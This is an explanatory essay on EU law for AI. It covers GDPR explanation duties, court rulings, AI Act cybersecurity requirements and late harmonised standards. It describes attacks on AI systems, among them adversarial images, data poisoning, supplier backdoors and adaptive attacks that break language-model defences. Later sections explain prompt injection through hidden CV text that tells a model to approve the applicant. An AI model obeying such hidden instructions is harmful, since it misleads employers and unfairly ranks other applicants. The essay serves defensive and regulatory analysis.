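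Both papers use an invented hospital case. A patient with COVID-19 symptoms arrives during a severe outbreak, and blood tests suggest an infection. A doctor would normally decide whether to admit the patient to intermediate care, but no doctor is available for several hours. The patient may instead let an AI system decide from a chest X-ray. The authors reason that Article 22 applies because the diagnosis affects the patient's mental state, access to treatment and need to isolate. They consider the decision lawful if the patient explicitly consents or a law authorises it. Consent is the weaker basis, since a sick person whose only alternative is to wait for hours has limited freedom to refuse.

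The team built the system on ResNet-50, a standard neural network for images. The 2021 paper gives examples of explanations for it, from general information before a decision to counterfactuals afterward. It concludes that the complexity of modern machine learning is hard to reconcile with the law's demand for explanations that non-experts can follow.

The 2022 paper adds a credit scoring case, which uses a table of applicants' data and much simpler models. It follows an earlier proposal by legal scholars that explanations should be more detailed when the risk is higher. General information about the system may be enough when the risk is low. People at medium risk should get an explanation for their group, and people at high risk should get one for their own case. Both the patient and the loan applicant are in the high-risk class, where explanations are hardest to provide.

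The authors identify several obstacles. Data, models and training methods are becoming more complex, and explanation methods add another layer that people may not understand. Some of these methods, including SHAP, need too much computation for very large models. Current AI finds correlations, so it can't establish the causal link between facts and decision that people expect from a satisfactory reason. Even a meaningful explanation may not help someone who lacks the time, attention or technical knowledge to use it. The authors found that simple credit models may have some of these limits too, and that a generally understandable explanation of the X-ray system might be impossible.

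### Trustworthiness-by-design

If the GDPR strictly required a full explanation, regulators would have to ban many advanced systems or tolerate breaches of the law. The 2022 paper proposes a third option, which is to treat explanation as one safeguard among several, along with human review, the right to contest decisions, audits and impact assessments. Developers would plan for all of these from the start, an approach called trustworthiness-by-design. It is broader than the explainability-by-design of the 2020 report, under which developers would consider from the start how to explain a system to users and regulators. It is also a retreat, because the group now doubted that explanation alone could protect people.

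Several of the proposed measures don't require examining the model's inner workings. A bank could check its training data for bias against minorities, or check whether its scoring leads to ruinous loans for people with gambling problems. A hospital could track whether one group is misdiagnosed more often and send that group's cases to a doctor for a second decision. The organisation would include these findings in its GDPR impact assessment and ideally publish part of the assessment. It would also have to justify the system under the GDPR's general principles, such as fairness and accuracy. Malgieri developed this idea separately in *“Just” Algorithms* (2021).

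These checks are good at finding patterns across thousands of decisions, but they can miss an error in one person's file. They also rely heavily on organisations assessing themselves. Still, Bordt and colleagues, who are critics of the JRC group, agreed with its main point. They also thought that other mechanisms could often achieve the aims of explanation duties better.

The paper goes further and suggests that high performance might justify losing an understandable explanation where it could save lives. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) describes a wider debate in medicine about whether high accuracy is enough. The X-ray system's results are a reason for caution, because it was right in 99% of cases but detected only 85% of the infections. Both figures can hold if infections are rare. Among 1,000 patients with 20 infections, the system would find 17, miss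 3 and raise 7 false alarms, which makes 10 errors. If half of the 1,000 patients were infected, as might happen in the paper's hypothetical outbreak, it would miss 75 and its accuracy would fall to about 92%. A hospital that wants to rely on performance instead of explanation therefore has to measure that performance in the conditions of actual use.

According to the 2022 paper, full technical transparency also helps attackers, including by revealing ways to corrupt the explanations themselves. Giving an auditor the complete details and the public a shorter account would reduce this risk.

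### What the courts and the AI Act have settled

On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice largely ended the dispute that the 2020 report had avoided. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The Court held that Article 15 gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must describe, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

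Under the ruling, a company also can't refuse to explain a decision simply by invoking trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This partly answers the bouncer problem, since an independent body can check the explanation, but only if it has the skill to do so.

The Court's approach is workable for a loan, but applying it to an X-ray raises the central problem of the 2021 paper. The patient's data are pixels, and the smallest change to them that would reverse the diagnosis may be an adversarial example, which no doctor would recognise as a sign of health. The law now requires an intelligible explanation, but that requirement doesn't make a neural network's reasons intelligible.

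Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even when a human makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a machine takes alone. However, the Court ruled in the *SCHUFA* case in 2023 that a credit score already counts as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 applies to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It doesn't require the model itself to be readable, so Rudin's objection still applies.

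In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may take them. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. A bank could then automate its refusals with less legal doubt, but the proposal would not make the bank's explanations more accurate.

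## How can an AI system meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement?

In September 2023 the group published a Joint Research Centre report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*. Henrik Junklewitz wrote it with Ronan Hamon, Antoine-Alexandre André, Tatjana Evas, Josep Soler Garrido and Sanchez. The report is based on the Commission's 2021 proposal because Parliament and Council were still negotiating the Act. Article 15 of the proposal required high-risk AI systems to be secure against attack. But the 2020 report had already concluded that no defence can guarantee the security of a complex model, so it was unclear whether a company could lawfully sell a high-risk system that depends on such a model.

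### Four principles

The cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and only indirectly to its parts. A provider doesn't have to prove that the model is secure by itself, as long as something else in the system stops attackers from exploiting the model's weaknesses.

The provider needs a security risk assessment to decide what measures to take, because Article 15 is general and doesn't specify which attacks matter for a bank or a hospital. Junklewitz and colleagues want the provider to study the system's design and intended use, work out who could attack each component and with what result, and turn the Article into specific requirements for those components. The provider then chooses measures and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This process is part of the wider risk management under Article 9, so the provider has to consider harm to people's health, safety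 and rights, not just its own losses.

The measures should combine ordinary security with AI-specific controls, from initial design to the end of the product's life. The 2021 report on cars had already recommended both, because a legitimate user can upload a manipulated image despite passwords, updates and logs, and an attacker can still break into a system whose model is robust. The 2023 report calls this combination security-in-depth, though most specialists call it defence in depth.

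Finally, there are limits to how well anyone can secure a model. The authors thought that measures elsewhere in the system could often make up for these limits, but that for some high-risk systems that use emerging AI technologies, "it may not be feasible to achieve compliance". It was notable that the Commission's own scientists published this about its proposal, because providers can't legally sell a high-risk system that doesn't comply.

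### One model in two settings

The report shows why context matters by comparing a model that trained staff run offline with the same model open to uploads from the public. Suppose the model sorts photographs of skin by how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The details below are invented to show how an assessment might go.

| | Offline, trained staff | Open to public uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Must enter the clinic, recruit an employee or tamper with the model before delivery | Anyone can send images, read the answers and try again |
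| Control on the model | Checks on the training data and the supplier; tests with poor light and other cameras | The same, plus training on adversarial examples |
| Control on the system | Locked computer without a network; staff take the photographs; signed updates | User accounts, a cap on uploads, alerts for unusual series of images, a nurse who reviews the results |
| Remaining risk | A backdoor from the supplier; a dishonest insider | Altered images that pass every check and move real emergencies down the queue |

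The model would score the same on any laboratory test of robustness in both settings. But in the clinic, few people could exploit poor robustness, so the provider might justify spending little on adversarial training. Online, a patient who wants to be seen sooner has a motive to manipulate the image and plenty of chances to do it. A backdoor that came with the model would work even offline, so the clinic still has to check where its model came from.

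### How much does a second layer add?

Some made-up numbers show what defence in depth can achieve. Suppose the online model misjudges 20% of manipulated photographs and a separate detector misses 10% of them. An attack succeeds only if both layers fail:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{detector fails} \mid \text{model fails})$$

If the layers fail independently, the second factor is 10% and the result is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. But if every photograph that gets past the detector also fools the model, the result is 10%, the same as with the detector alone.

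The 20% and the 10% come from tests with a fixed set of photographs, and they don't apply to an attacker who adapts to both layers. Such an attacker can succeed more often by searching for changes that mislead the model and also look harmless to the detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to twelve published defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

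An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, an attacker with 50 independent attempts has a chance of $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once. A limit of five attempts per account reduces this to about 10%, but an attacker who opens ten accounts has 50 attempts again.

This affects which layers a provider should choose, but it doesn't refute the JRC group's case for using layers. Two neural networks trained on similar photographs may share weaknesses, for the same reason that adversarial examples transfer between models. An upload limit, or a nurse who takes a second photograph, fails for different reasons than a neural network does, so an attacker has to solve a separate problem to get past either.

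### What the adopted Article 15 requires

The Act's final text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, fits the report's approach well. Paragraph 5 requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, and the technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The clinic and the online service could therefore need different measures.

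The paragraph also lists the attacks that these solutions must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The Commission's 2021 proposal named only the three classes from the 2020 report, and lawmakers added the others during the negotiations.

It is unclear whether the drafters took the list from Sanchez and his co-authors. The shared mentions of data poisoning and adversarial examples are weak evidence, since every survey of the field includes them. "Model flaws" is stronger evidence, because Nolte and colleagues found no established counterpart for the term in machine learning research. Still, two parts of the same Commission could have picked it up from a common source or in conversation, and matching words don't show which text influenced which.

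Nolte and colleagues also criticise the term itself, because a flaw in software usually means a programmer's mistake, while the other items on the list exploit models that work as designed. They propose to read it as any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability, which is sensible but nearly circular. They suggest testing whether a vulnerability is AI-specific by imagining that a program with hand-written rules replaces the model. If the vulnerability would disappear, it is AI-specific. In the skin example, the manipulated photograph exploits an AI-specific vulnerability by this test, but the stolen password doesn't. Theft of the model file is harder to classify, because a thief could copy a rule-based program too, yet the Article treats confidentiality attacks as AI-specific.

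The same authors read the duty on systems more strictly than the JRC group. Because paragraph 5 names training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model separately, they conclude that a provider must assess each component individually and then combine the results. The two readings are compatible if a provider may examine a component and decide that it needs no further protection. But combining separate results brings back the problem that layers can fail together.

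Another criticism is that Article 15 requires "technical and organisational measures" against accidental errors but mentions only technical solutions against attacks. This is odd, because much of the clinic's security depends on trained staff. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to take organisational measures, which narrows the gap but doesn't settle what the provider must do.

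They also find the required level of security unclear. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks, perhaps because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own mistakes. The Act accepts that some risk will remain, which they consider unavoidable because nobody can foresee every attack and attackers adapt to each defence.

### A direct duty on the largest models

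The principle that the law regulates systems now has an important exception. After the 2021 proposal, lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable of these models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model itself. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

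According to Nolte and colleagues, the threats include theft of the model, accidental leaks and circumvention of its safety measures. The provider must also test the model with simulated attacks. If a hospital's high-risk system contains such a model, both sets of duties apply, so the model's developer and the hospital's supplier are each responsible for security.

The exception makes sense because one model may serve thousands of products. A thief who copies the model can run it without the controls around those products, so protecting each system separately is not enough. But Article 55 doesn't require robustness against accidental problems such as noisy data, and Nolte and colleagues found no explanation for the omission. They also ask whether "adequate" means less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. It probably doesn't, because the German, French, Spanish and Italian versions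 each use the same word for both.

### When the model's answer is the decision

Evidence since 2023 supports the JRC group's warning that model-level defences have limits. For image models, even measuring progress is difficult. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on clean and manipulated images, and call the model robust if the difference is small. But a model that falls from 60% to 55% under attack has a smaller drop than one that falls from 95% to 70%, even though it is less accurate in both conditions. Nolte and colleagues warn that providers could choose whichever measure makes their product look best, and they call for research on this "robustness hacking". They also report a continuing dispute over whether making a model more robust necessarily makes it less accurate.

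The problem is more basic for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers may never fully stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. His example is an applicant who adds invisible text to a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. The 2021 report on cars had similarly noted that AI has no equivalent of the prepared statement.

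David C therefore recommends limiting what the system around the model can do. When a model reads text from a stranger, it should have no more access to tools and data than that stranger would. Developers should log failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually need several tries. Blocking known phrases is weak protection, as there are endless ways to reword an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice. The JRC group had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier.

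Restricting the model's privileges would hardly help in Sanchez's own example, a CV sorter. Sorting job applications is a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the system can do harm without access to any tools because its score decides who gets an interview. The provider could remove text that a human reader can't see, or have the model extract only dates and qualifications and use ordinary software to compare them with the job's requirements. A recruiter could also read a sample of the CVs at each end of the ranking. Applicants could still mislead the model with visible sentences, as they can mislead recruiters, but a trick that works on one widely used model works at every employer that relies on it.

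So the JRC group's warning applies mainly where attackers have easy access, the model's answer determines the outcome, and nobody checks that answer independently. Elsewhere, imperfect models can probably comply, because the Act requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable.

### Standards that arrive late

Technical standards are supposed to define what is acceptable. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, for a set of them in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest, including the one on cybersecurity, were still in development.

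The delay is partly because AI security is still changing quickly. A standard records what experts already agree on, and Article 8 of the Act likewise ties compliance to the generally acknowledged state of the art. If researchers break a promising defence within a year of its publication, a committee can't responsibly standardise it. In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), ENISA concluded that general security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 could meet much of the need, since AI is software, but would require guidance on applying them to AI. It found gaps in tracing the origin of data and AI components and in measuring robustness, and it considered some areas too immature to standardise fully.

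The JRC group came to a similar view in a 2024 article by Hamon and colleagues, including Sanchez. They named three challenges: the variety and complexity of AI technologies, the assessment of risks specific to AI, and the development of systems that are secure by design. They also saw a lack of established security practice made for AI. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a JRC brief from the same year, the Commission's scientists wrote that they expected the committees' standards to deal with risks to people more than risks to the organisation, apply to products, and be precise enough to check. Many existing standards for managing security fall short because a company can have excellent procedures and still sell a vulnerable product.

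The planned cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, follows the law closely. Its scope, as described in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry, repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word. The standard is meant to provide objective criteria for judging technical solutions. It also covers organisational measures, which would fill the gap that Nolte and colleagues criticised. Work began in October 2024, according to DIN, the German standards institute. The draft opened for public comment more than eight months after the due date in the CEN-CENELEC record, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notice set a deadline of 15 July for responses.

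A provider that wants guidance sooner can use ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a finished European standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The Commission's request did not include ETSI, which is a third European standards body. Following its standard may help a provider build a secure product but doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers providers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give that presumption either.

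### The Cyber Resilience Act and the new dates

The draft prEN 18282 leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which the JRC group considered half of the task. Much of that half falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products. Under Article 12 of that law, if a high-risk AI system meets the law's essential requirements, authorities also treat it as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15, but only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part. So a declaration that covers passwords and updates but not poisoned data or manipulated inputs shouldn't count as proof that the manufacturer has secured the model.

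The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amending regulation, copies this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. It also postpones the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The stated reasons are delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The cybersecurity duty on the most capable general-purpose models was not delayed and has applied since August 2025.

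If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The rule protects earlier investments, but it may discourage security improvements. For example, a provider that learns in 2029 of a new attack on its model might need to retrain or redesign the system to stop it. If that counts as a significant change, the provider would have to make the whole system comply with the Act.
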